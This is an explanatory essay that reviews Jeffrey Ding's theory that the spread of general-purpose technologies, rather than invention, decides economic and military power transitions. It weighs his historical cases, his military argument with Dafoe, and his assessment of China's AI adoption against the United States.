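# Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory of AI and great-power military competition

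## What does Ding's theory say, and does history support it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how new technologies change the balance of power between states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that put new technology to use throughout their economies, and that inventing it first mattered less.

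Ding takes a side in a long debate among historians and political scientists about why one leading economy replaces another. As the IMF (2024) noted in a review of his book, Japan once looked set to become the next economic superpower because its firms dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors. Similar reasoning now drives the race between China and the United States to master AI.

A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy and depends on complementary inventions to deliver its benefits. Ding told the American think tank EIG (2024) that the usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into wide and effective use after its invention. A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in eighteenth-century Britain, whose early dominance is supposed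 to make a country the leading economy.

Ding's question is narrower than his book's title suggests. He asks how technology produced an economic power transition, meaning a change in which great power has the most productive economy. In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast from a European think tank, he said he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. His main measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. If an economy grows by 3% and extra workers and machines account for two points of that, the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. Ding takes from the historian Paul Kennedy the view that military and political influence follows economic leadership, but his own theory covers only the economy.

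### Two accounts of how technology lifts a country

The leading-sector theory, which Kennedy helped to popularise, is roughly that a country makes a breakthrough, builds a new industry on it before anyone else can, and earns monopoly profits while rivals try to catch up. The gains come early and are concentrated in one or two industries. A government that believes this will fund its best scientists, support its most advanced firms and try to stop their secrets from leaking abroad.

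Ding disagrees on the timing, the source of the advantage and the number of industries that gain. A general-purpose technology does little for national productivity at first, because each industry has to develop its own complementary inventions and reorganize its work. Ding illustrated this for ECIPE with the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Early adopters of electricity kept most of this arrangement and used motors to drive groups of machines. The large gains came only when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. By Ding's account, about four decades passed between the electric dynamo and an economy-wide boost in productivity.

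If growth comes this way, a monopoly on the invention is worth less than it seems. The advantage goes to the country whose construction firms, food manufacturers and machine shops adopt the technology soonest and most thoroughly. Productivity should then rise in many industries at once.

This advantage may still matter even though easy communication now carries good ideas across borders quickly. In his answer to ECIPE, Ding drew on a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new technology now takes less time to travel between the leading firms of different countries, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own national economies has widened. On that evidence, the slow part of diffusion happens inside countries, as Ding's theory holds.

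Many institutions could speed up adoption, but Ding concentrates on what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. A few inventors cannot apply it everywhere themselves. Somebody has to turn their knowledge into standard methods and teach those methods to large numbers of ordinary engineers, who can then use them in industries the inventors never considered. Ding told ECIPE that skills are among the biggest bottlenecks to adoption and affect every other institution, though he granted that he could have studied a wider set of institutions.

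### The United States, Britain and Germany, 1870–1914

Ding compared the two theories in the book and in a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*. He developed the method in his 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*. For each industrial revolution, Ding lists the candidate leading sectors and the candidate general-purpose technologies, then checks when growth came, where the winning country's advantage lay and how widely the gains spread. He also considers two rival explanations: that foreign threats push states to innovate, and that different types of capitalism suit different types of technology.

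The decades before the First World War offer the clearest test of Ding's theory against the leading-sector view. Britain was losing its economic lead while the United States and Germany grew fast, and the United States took the lead in productivity. Germany never overtook even Britain in total factor productivity, Ding told ECIPE. The leading-sector view would have predicted that Germany would come out ahead. German firms made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs in 1913, chemistry was the most scientific industry of the age, and some of the best American students went to German universities for their doctorates.

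A historian who cared more about industrial output than about productivity would judge the leading-sector theory less harshly, because Germany did rise in this period. In *Research*, a summary of his publications, Ding describes the same chapter as a study of "America and Germany's overtaking of Britain". He defends his focus on productivity by arguing that it is what sustains growth over the long run.

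Ding argues that the United States had an advantage over Germany in machine tools, the lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut and shape metal. With these tools, factories could make parts so nearly identical that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles all used the same few operations, so an improvement in one trade was soon useful in the others. By 1907 American machine intensity, a measure of how heavily industry relied on machinery, was more than twice the British and German rates.

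The growth was also broad. The "great inventions" of the period, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, account for only 29% of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909. This is evidence against the view that a few prominent industries drove the country's growth, but it does not show that machine tools produced the other 71%, which could have had many sources.

In his article, Ding dates electricity's effect on productivity to after 1914. The United States had already passed Britain by then, so electricity came too late to explain the change. Machine tools had been spreading through American workshops for decades, so their gains would have come at about the right time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review of Ding's book, nevertheless lists electrification among the causes of the American rise.

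Ding finds that even in chemistry, a field Germany led, the United States had the advantage in putting the technology to use. Universities such as MIT took processes common to many kinds of chemical production, such as crystallisation, and made them into a general discipline, chemical engineering. Its graduates could work in petroleum or food preservation as readily as in dyes. Engineering education also grew more broadly, from 6 American engineering schools in 1862 to 126 in 1917.

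The count of schools is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes years after the United States had taken the productivity lead, so some of the schools opened too late to have helped. Growing industries also create demand for engineers, so the schools could be partly a result of American success. And American wages were high by European standards, which gave employers a reason to buy machines whatever the local colleges taught. These doubts weaken Ding's explanation of the contrast with Germany more than the contrast itself. The United States took the productivity lead even though Germany dominated the world market in the most advanced industry of the day.

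### Britain's rise and Japan's failed challenge

The leading-sector account of Britain between 1780 and 1840 centres on cotton and heroic inventors such as James Watt. Ding again objects mainly to the timing. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary of the chapter, productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding told The Wire China that the general-purpose technology that mattered was cheap iron, which made early mechanisation possible in one trade after another.

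On this account, Britain's advantage over France and the Netherlands was its large number of competent mechanics, who learned applied mechanics outside the universities, in mechanics' institutes and at evening lectures. A popular alternative explanation is that Britain had coal. Ding replied to ECIPE that the Netherlands already had cheap access to coal when iron machinery took off, yet did not adopt the machinery as widely as Britain did. This reply works well for the Netherlands, but Ding said that it applies to France only "to a lesser extent".

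Japan is the most useful of the cases because the expected change of leadership never happened there. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and by the early 1990s Japan's income per head had reached about 85% of the American level. According to the leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, its total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4% a year in 1983–91 to 0.2% in the 1990s.

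Ding argues that Japan excelled at making computers and related equipment but used them less than the United States did. American firms put computers to work across the economy, including in services, and could draw on a much broader supply of software engineers and computer scientists. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that such a case is valuable because Japan excelled in the new industry without spreading the technology as widely. A sceptic could otherwise argue that countries which monopolise a new industry also tend to spread its technology widely, making it impossible to tell the two causes apart.

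The Japanese case is stronger evidence against the leading-sector theory than for Ding's. It shows that dominance in new industries is not enough, but it cannot show that slow computerisation caused the stagnation, because much else went wrong in Japan in the same years. David Kang of the University of Southern California, another contributor to the roundtable, blames a long unwillingness to make economic reforms, and adds that Japan's population was too small for it to match the United States in total output. Ding replies to the point about size that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, and that Japan ranked high on both in the early 1990s, but he does not address reform.

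### How much the cases can bear

Three main cases are few for a theory about the rise and fall of great powers. Ding's doctoral thesis had only these three and a chapter on China, but his book adds a statistical test that includes countries beyond the great powers. The test relates the strength of a country's software engineering skill infrastructure to computerisation, the spread of computers through its economy. If Ding is right, countries with a broader base of software skills should have computerised more. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University, who opened the roundtable, thinks the book's quantitative evidence and case studies support Ding's argument.

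Ding argues that skills lead to adoption, adoption raises productivity, and productivity changes which economy leads. The test's outcome is computerisation, so it covers only the link between skills and adoption, and the other links rest on the historical cases. The test also covers only one technology. Rich countries tend to have both more programmers and more computers, so a correlation between the two does not by itself show that one causes the other.

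The long lags create a harder problem. If a technology can take forty years to raise productivity, several earlier inventions could explain any given boom, and the historian has to pick one. The usual list, which Ding himself gave to EIG, pairs the steam engine with the first industrial revolution and electricity with the second. In his book, he instead attributes the first to iron and the machinery made from it, and the second to machine tools. The book and the list agree only on the third, which both attribute to the computer.

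These choices are principled, at least in the American case, because a technology cannot have caused the United States to overtake a rival if its gains arrived afterward. But the same flexibility would let a defender rescue the theory from almost any result by finding another technology whose timing fits better. The comparison between countries limits this freedom. After choosing machine tools, Ding still needed the United States to be ahead of Britain and Germany in using machinery, and the 1907 figures could have shown that it was not.

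Drezner similarly argues that the theory is useful only in retrospect. Unless analysts can identify general-purpose technologies in advance, telling them apart from leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". If green energy turned out to have more widespread uses than AI, a country that had trained its workforce for AI would have built the wrong institutions.

Ding replies in the roundtable that forecasting is difficult but not hopeless. He cites the economist Sergio Petralia, who finds the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary and counts how many technological classes they fall into. A technology that appears in many classes is a good candidate for a general-purpose technology. This answers part of the objection, since patents appear long before any productivity boom. But patents record inventions, while Ding's theory is about how widely a technology is used. A technology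 could appear in patents of every class and still be too expensive or unreliable for most firms to adopt.

Drezner also doubts that any politician will act on a process that takes decades. Ding cites the workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act as long-term investment in skills. He adds that leaders can at least learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away foreign students who would become engineers. He makes no apology for leaving policymakers to put his findings into practice, since he saw his own job as explaining how technological revolutions change the ranking of powers.

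Wei and Solingen question the institutional half of the theory. They want a way to tell good systems of skill formation from poor ones before the outcome is known. They suggest that Ding tends to conclude that institutions suited diffusion because diffusion happened, which would make his explanation impossible to disprove.

Ding concedes much of this. He agrees that he does not specify which arrangements work, and notes that they have changed from one revolution to the next, from night lectures for mechanics to university degrees in computer science. But he says their function has stayed the same, which is to broaden and systematise the engineering knowledge that a particular technology needs. That function is hard to test precisely, but it can be tested, because researchers can count engineers, or the colleges that train them, before they look at productivity. Ding moves in that direction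 in the book's statistical chapter by treating software skills as a separate variable.

Ding mostly leaves open why some countries build such systems and others do not. He suggests that decentralised systems of science and education may respond faster when the demand for skills shifts. He also sees a political obstacle. The benefits of wide adoption are spread over many industries, none of which has much reason to lobby for it, whereas a policy that favours one leading sector has a small group of winners who know they will benefit.

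## How does a widely used technology change military power?

Ding's theory covers only the economy, and he relies on Kennedy for the step from higher productivity to stronger armed forces. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding said he concentrates on economic power because it is the most "fungible" kind, and a country can convert it into military strength.

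Brooks and Wohlforth (2016), however, argue in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* that turning economic power into military power is far harder than it used to be, because advanced weapons are now so complex that even a rich country may need a long time to learn how to design and build them. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Dartmouth's *The Once and Future Superpower* (2016) summarises, they conclude that it is now harder for rising powers to rise and for established ones to fall.

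That conclusion fits Ding's doubts about China overtaking the United States, but it weakens the argument he takes from Kennedy. If countries turn wealth into weapons slowly and unreliably, one could lead in productivity for decades without leading in military power.

### General-purpose military transformations

Ding makes a more direct argument about armed forces in *Engines of power* (2023), written with Allan Dafoe, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Ding and Dafoe describe what they call a general-purpose military transformation, the broad, delayed change that a general-purpose technology brings to armed forces. They compare military effectiveness, or how efficiently a force turns resources into fighting power, to productivity in an economy, and military branches and units to industries.

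Most research on military innovation looks at a single development, such as the nuclear weapon or the aircraft carrier. Each has few uses, though these can greatly change strategy. Scholars explain which countries adopt such innovations by asking whether they suit a force's budget, culture and organisation. A computer has many more uses, since its ability to process data helps with targeting, logistics and code-breaking. Ding and Dafoe suggest a rough language test for such widely useful technologies. People speak of the computerisation of the military, but have no equivalent word for aircraft engines.

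The gains arrive late, because each branch has to retrain its people, reorganise and wait for complementary inventions. A general-purpose technology also strengthens a military indirectly, by making factories more productive, which allows a country to produce more and better arms. Ding and Dafoe cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. His finding gives some support to the link between economic and military power, though most of those wars involved much simpler weapons than today's.

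Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military benefits more from a general-purpose technology if it can draw on the civilian economy. Most uses of such a technology are civilian, so most of the engineers, suppliers and improvements are in the civilian economy too. Access to them lets a force pursue many applications at once, though a force without it may still master one or two.

Ding and Dafoe disagree with Drezner and with Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, who expect commercial technologies to narrow the gaps between armed forces. Horowitz reasons that military algorithms should spread quickly around the world if they closely resemble civilian ones, but adds that computing costs could price out all but the wealthiest countries. Ding and Dafoe answer that buying one electric dynamo does not electrify an army. In their view, a general-purpose technology reinforces the existing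 military ranking if the countries with the strongest forces also have the strongest civilian industry. By the same reasoning, a challenger with stronger civilian industry would gain on the leader.

### How electricity entered warfare

Ding and Dafoe test their argument on electricity, mainly from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War. Many observers at the time expected electric weapons. Writers predicted electric shells and rays of destruction, and the inventor of the Gatling gun claimed that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world.

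There is a convincing case that electricity had a broad effect on military power. Armed forces used it for searchlights that guarded harbours at night, for telephones and radio, and for firing guns, although the predicted death rays never came. The dreadnought, the most celebrated new battleship of the period, also depended on electricity. Its electrical communications and range finders let officers direct the heavy guns centrally and hit distant ships. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico.

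The evidence on timing is more mixed. Ding and Dafoe study radio and the electric firing of guns, each in one military service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late.

| Use | Entered service | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Royal Navy, with a patchy global network by 1914 |
| Aircraft radio | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | German air force, 1938 |
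| Electric firing of naval guns | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet had centrally directed firing by 1914 |
| Electric miniguns | 1950s | Vietnam War, 1960s | The United States bought 10,000 during the Vietnam War |

Resistance inside the services explains part of the delay. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The miniguns are a weaker example, because an army that did not have a particular gun before the 1950s was not necessarily slow to electrify.

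Naval radio spread about as quickly as the submarine, which Ding and Dafoe use as their example of a narrow technology with a fast effect. The US Navy introduced the *Holland*, generally considered the first modern submarine, in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. Britain's navy went from its first radio sets to a rough global network in almost the same years. So one application of a general-purpose technology can spread quickly. It took longer for many applications to accumulate across many services, a process that Ding and Dafoe date as lasting until the Second World War.

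Most of their evidence on production also comes from the Second World War. Electric motors had allowed factories to standardise their work and expand, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the war, more than Britain and Germany combined. Allied planners made electricity one of their highest bombing priorities because so many German industries needed it. War production clearly depended on electric power, but the United States also had a much larger economy than Britain or Germany, and the aircraft totals do not separate the effect of size from that of using electricity well.

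### Why Britain electrified its forces and Russia did not

To test the claim about industry, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and in 1904 Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships in the first demonstration of electronic warfare.

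Russia had pockets of expertise, but it had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled people elsewhere. It imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers, and its own industry could not replace them when war cut off the imports. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Poor communications hurt Russia badly at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914. One of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could learn their marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

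Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia failed simply because it was poor or because its officers disliked new technology. Russia entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some of them as good as any foreign design, and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its *Bars* class sank eight merchant vessels in 1916–17, compared with 15 sunk by British submarines over the whole war. If poverty or conservatism had been the main obstacle, Russia should have fallen as far behind in submarines as in electrification.

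This clever comparison counts against the idea that Russian officers resisted everything new, but it is less successful at ruling out poverty. A poor country can concentrate its few experts on submarines, but it would have too few for a technology that every branch needs, so general underdevelopment would produce much the same pattern. Russia's submarines also relied on German diesel-electric engines, so the two technologies were not fully separate.

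Electrification was difficult for the US Army even with a strong civilian industry. Shortly before the war, the army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while private employers paid about $100 for similar skills. The army also had to give up its preference for direct current in coastal forts, because civilian utilities had moved to alternating current and running separate systems had become expensive.

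### What Ding and Dafoe expect from AI

Ding and Dafoe think the debate about military AI pays too much attention to autonomous weapons. They expect larger effects in communications, intelligence, logistics and support for commanders' decisions, along with indirect gains from more efficient manufacturing. Applying Ding's argument about skill infrastructure to the military, they expect a broad supply of AI engineers to matter more than star researchers or the most advanced systems, because somebody has to adapt general models to many specific military tasks.

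Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI might not transform military power until around the 2050s, if its effects take as long as electricity's did, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Several influential studies had predicted that the transformation would come within ten to twenty years.

That date depends heavily on which period is counted. Four decades is roughly how long American industry took to electrify. If one instead counts from the dynamo of 1866 to the Second World War, when Ding and Dafoe consider the military transformation complete, the same method gives a date in the 2080s. The wait could also be shorter, because some evidence they mention in a footnote suggests that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity.

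Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they studied only one case and that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously. They finished revising the article on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2050s date is better read as an illustration of how long such changes have taken than as a forecast.

### Can China's armed forces draw on its civilian industry?

A country can have excellent AI companies and still have armed forces that make little use of the technology. American policymakers increasingly believe that China has a decisive advantage in military adoption because of military-civil fusion, a policy meant to put civilian firms and universities at the service of the armed forces. Ding disputes this in a working paper, *The Best of Both Worlds?*, which the journal *Security Studies* has asked him to revise and resubmit.

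Ding measures how much the defence and commercial sectors share through four channels: research and development, technology and technical know-how, infrastructure, and financial investment. He first checks the measure against past assessments of the Soviet Union, then applies it to China. He finds that China lags significantly behind the United States in efficiently using the same technologies, facilities and personnel for both military and industrial purposes. Chinese assessments also describe a vast gap, though Chinese officials who want more money for integration have a reason to stress it.

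Specialists on the Chinese military are less dismissive of fusion. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) agreed that fusion was unlikely to produce the seamless integration the Communist Party wants, but called it a critical enabler of China's military rise. She also warned that the People's Liberation Army had repeatedly modernised faster than outsiders predicted. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, concludes that fusion has accelerated modernisation, but that bureaucratic delays and poor organisation have held back joint research.

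China is still changing the policy. Cheung (2025) reports in *Back to the Future* that a newer programme, National Strategic Integration, aims to integrate civilian and military systems across many fields, but that it is opaque and still at an early stage. Cheung also reports that leaders from the defence industry have moved into the Politburo and senior provincial posts, which could give the programme more political weight than earlier efforts had.

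Most of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Ding compares China's level of integration with America's, whereas Kania and Lee ask whether fusion has helped China improve on its own past. China can therefore be behind the United States and still be improving.

Kania's point about modernisation is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the Chinese military has advanced so quickly with weak civilian links, those links may matter less than Ding and Dafoe suppose. They could reply that new missiles and ships resemble Russia's submarines, which a state can build by concentrating its experts. That is plausible, but it would let them dismiss almost any Chinese success as too narrow to count. A fairer test would measure how widely Chinese units use AI in everyday work such as maintenance, supply and intelligence analysis, and how well it works there.

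### Software that its operators cannot use

Even a force with good access to civilian technology can adopt it badly. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding traces several American military accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, developers settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators mostly give feedback near the end, when changes are difficult and expensive.

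In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. In the 1970s an engineer with combat experience had pressed the contractor to add an indicator showing how fast a target's altitude was changing. Without it, operators in combat had to work out the change themselves by comparing readings from different moments.

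Ding finds a similar history behind the Patriot air-defence system. Three of its 12 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war were friendly-fire incidents, and earlier tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for missiles. He also examines the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after touch-screen steering controls confused its crew, killing ten sailors. The navy later surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

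For contrast, Ding looks at the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, had developed a flight-planning tool through repeated trials with its users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, the team used feedback from operators to fix it within 12 hours.

These cases show how poor design can cause a trained crew to fail, but not how often it does. Ding chose three well-known accidents, so his evidence does not show how many systems built by the waterfall method worked safely. The one success was a single mission in which a software failure would have done less harm than a mistaken missile launch. Still, the cases give a practical reason for the long delays the theory predicts, because designers need to learn how people use a system under pressure. A force that rushes AI into service to get ahead may have accidents instead. Ding doubts that the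 Pentagon has changed, citing a Software Engineering Institute assessment that found a significant mismatch between the Pentagon's praise for more flexible methods and its use of them.

### Wars do not wait for diffusion

One objection to Ding and Dafoe is that a war can be won or lost while a technology is still spreading. At Tannenberg, decades before electrification was complete, a shortage of telephones and trained signallers helped destroy a Russian army. A single weapon can also matter immediately. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test.

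Ding and Dafoe accept that narrow technologies can affect military power quickly, and their submarine case depends on it. Ding also conceded to The Wire China that the innovation phase might be really important for some technologies, such as new medicines. Their best reply is that an early lead in one application of a general-purpose technology is seldom enough. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904 and still lost the war with Japan. Ten years later, its electrical industry was too weak to equip its armies properly. Britain, by contrast, could staff its wartime signals intelligence with some of the best electrical engineers of the day. This reply works better for long wars, in which industrial strength has time to matter, than for a short war that one surprising capability might decide.

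The war in Ukraine is a hard case for both sides of the argument. Both armies made small, cheap drones central to the fighting within about three years of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, much faster than four decades. Ding and Dafoe could reply that a drone is a narrow technology, and they follow Horowitz in listing drones separately from AI. But Ukraine built many of its drones from imported commercial parts, without a leading electronics industry, and used them to hold off a larger opponent. For this one application, at least, Horowitz's expectation that commercial technology narrows military gaps fits the evidence better than the claim that the advantage goes to the country with the stronger industrial base.

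## Is China ahead of the United States in putting AI to use?

Ding has judged since 2018 that China is behind the United States in AI, but his reasons have changed. In his early work he mostly compared the resources each country had for developing AI. From 2023 he put more weight on how well each country spreads new technology through its economy, the decisive factor in his theory.

### What Ding measured in 2018 and 2019

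In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI, and people were soon talking about an AI arms race that China was winning. To check whether it was, Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, built an AI Potential Index in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). The index estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100.

The index averages four scores. For hardware, Ding combined a country's share of semiconductor production with its share of financing for makers of a type of reprogrammable chip. He used the number of mobile phone users as a stand-in for data. The research score covers AI experts and presentations at a leading conference, and the commercial score covers AI companies and the investment they attracted.

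| Component | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial activity | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| AI Potential Index | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Qi Lu, the chief operating officer of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had argued that data would matter more than anything else, so Ding asked how much more it would have to matter for the two countries to tie. If data has a weight of *w* and each other component a weight of one, China's score (20*w* + 48.5) equals the United States' score (5.5*w* + 124.6) when *w* is about 5.2. Ding put it at "over four times".

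Ding called the index a first cut and cared more about the relative sizes than the exact numbers. The commercial score was especially unstable, because China's share of worldwide funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The index also leaves out most of what his later theory is about, so a country could score well on all four components even if most of its hospitals, farms and factories did not use AI.

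Ding reached a similar conclusion in June 2019, when he testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he found that China was not poised to overtake the United States. He saw American advantages in the quality of research, the fundamental layers of the industry on which applications depend, and key subfields. He also said that China's science ministry had picked a "national team" of companies, with Baidu leading on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities and Tencent on medical imaging.

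### The diffusion deficit

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, which is its ability to produce new-to-the-world advances, from its diffusion capacity, which is its ability to adopt advances widely, wherever they come from. A country has a diffusion deficit if its diffusion capacity lags well behind its innovation capacity. Ding had already presented the paper's argument to the same commission in February 2023, in testimony titled *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*.

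Ding acknowledges that the capacity to invent technology and the capacity to use it usually go together, since the country that invents a technique has a head start in using it. But even high-income countries depend heavily on knowledge from abroad, which accounts for 93% of their total factor productivity growth by one estimate Ding cites.

Ding measured the two capacities using the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted the relevant indicators into an innovation group and a diffusion group, and averaged each country's world rankings within each group. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and research spending by its top three firms. The diffusion group includes links between businesses and universities.

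| | Average rank for innovation | Average rank for diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China was almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind on diffusion.

These averages are a rough guide. The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, so a country can have a sizeable gap and still lead the world. An indicator that looks only at the best three universities or firms favours large countries, which have more to choose from. China is much poorer than most of the countries ranked above it, and poorer countries tend to adopt most technologies later. Some of China's deficit may therefore reflect its stage of development and could shrink as incomes rise.

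Ding also looked at how Chinese businesses had used earlier digital technologies. China has adopted some, such as mobile payments, on a huge scale, but he regards these as exceptions. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In a 2017 report that Ding was still citing in 2024, China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States.

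Ding supports the idea of a diffusion deficit with two precedents. One is the United States before 1914, which had the opposite imbalance, a "diffusion surplus", as ChinaTalk quotes from his article. Anyone who judged countries by their breakthroughs would have underestimated the United States, because its science was weaker than Europe's but it spread machine tools and chemical engineering unusually widely.

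The Soviet Union after the Second World War had a diffusion deficit, meaning it was better at inventing technologies than at spreading their use. Ding says Western assessments in the 1970s overestimated Soviet technology because they concentrated on new inventions. As an example, he told the *South China Morning Post* (2026) that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States had spread it most widely by 1970.

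The Soviet case is a weak guide to China's future. Soviet factories followed a central plan and faced little competition, whereas most Chinese manufacturers can lose customers if a rival automates first. The Soviet case does show that a state can have superb scientists and an inefficient economy for decades, and that foreign governments can fail to notice.

Ding told the commission that it may be right to look first at innovation when the subject is military power, prestige or control over supply chains.

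### Engineers and language models

Because putting AI to widespread use depends on a broad supply of engineers in Ding's theory, he objects to reports that infer Chinese strength from the country's number of computer science graduates. In his 2023 testimony, he instead counted universities where at least one researcher had published at a leading AI conference. The United States had 159 such universities in 2020–21, and China had 29.

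This is an odd measure of breadth, because a college can train hundreds of competent programmers without publishing anything, and a university that publishes at top conferences may teach very few people. American community colleges, which Ding wants the government to support, would mostly not qualify. His evidence on links between research and business is more relevant to his theory. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers coauthored by university and company researchers as China did. China's state news agency listed weak exchange between universities and companies among the country's main problems with AI talent.

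Ding also noted that China spent a smaller share of its income on public education in 2018 than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, though it spent far more on research. Since 2018, China has allowed universities to offer AI degrees. Ding said in 2023 that it was too early to judge the results.

Ding was more confident about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that China was "years, not months" behind. Chinese laboratories relied on foreign research, and censorship made it hard to release a chatbot. Of the models whose chips could be identified, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones. Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded that American politicians should not let fear of China stop them from regulating AI.

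That estimate proved wrong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised Americans, according to American Affairs, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. The mistake was about innovation, though, and under Ding's theory a country can do well at the frontier while most of its firms lag. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he had also described an "implementation gap": Chinese developers had not made language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses. DeepSeek and its competitors have since cut prices sharply, so that obstacle is now smaller.

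### Ding's advice to Washington

In *The Innovation Fallacy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024), Ding wrote that American leaders were too worried about keeping their best technology from China. He expects that effort to fail, because no country monopolised the basic inventions of earlier industrial revolutions. He would rather they increase the number of people who can apply AI, with more money for community colleges and for centres that test new technology for businesses. He also wants to expand services like the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which sends experienced specialists to help smaller manufacturers.

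Ding opposes denying visas to Chinese graduate students in technical fields. In 2023 he also asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it independent technical advice from 1972 to 1995. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he later expanded his proposals into a national strategy for AI adoption.

Drezner's objection that no politician plans decades ahead applies to most of this list. In the roundtable with his colleagues, he added that if the theory's lags are this long, leaders can do little through strategy, because the causes are decades old by the time one country overtakes another. Ding replied that leaders can at least avoid harmful policies. This reply is strongest for visas, since a government can stop refusing students immediately.

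American policy has moved the other way. Ding acknowledged to the *South China Morning Post* that the Trump administration recognises slow adoption as a bottleneck in its AI plan, but compared this to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out". He told UBS in June 2026 that he was most concerned about the combination of restrictions on foreign talent and cuts to higher education. Congress also remains preoccupied with leaks. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, at a House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

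### Is the United States still ahead in 2026?

Ding still thinks the United States is ahead. He told UBS that it has "a much larger margin to fail" and that it would be very surprising if China took the lead in spreading AI. Chinese businesses trail American firms in cloud computing and digital record-keeping, which makes it harder to connect a model to their work. They are also less willing to pay for language models.

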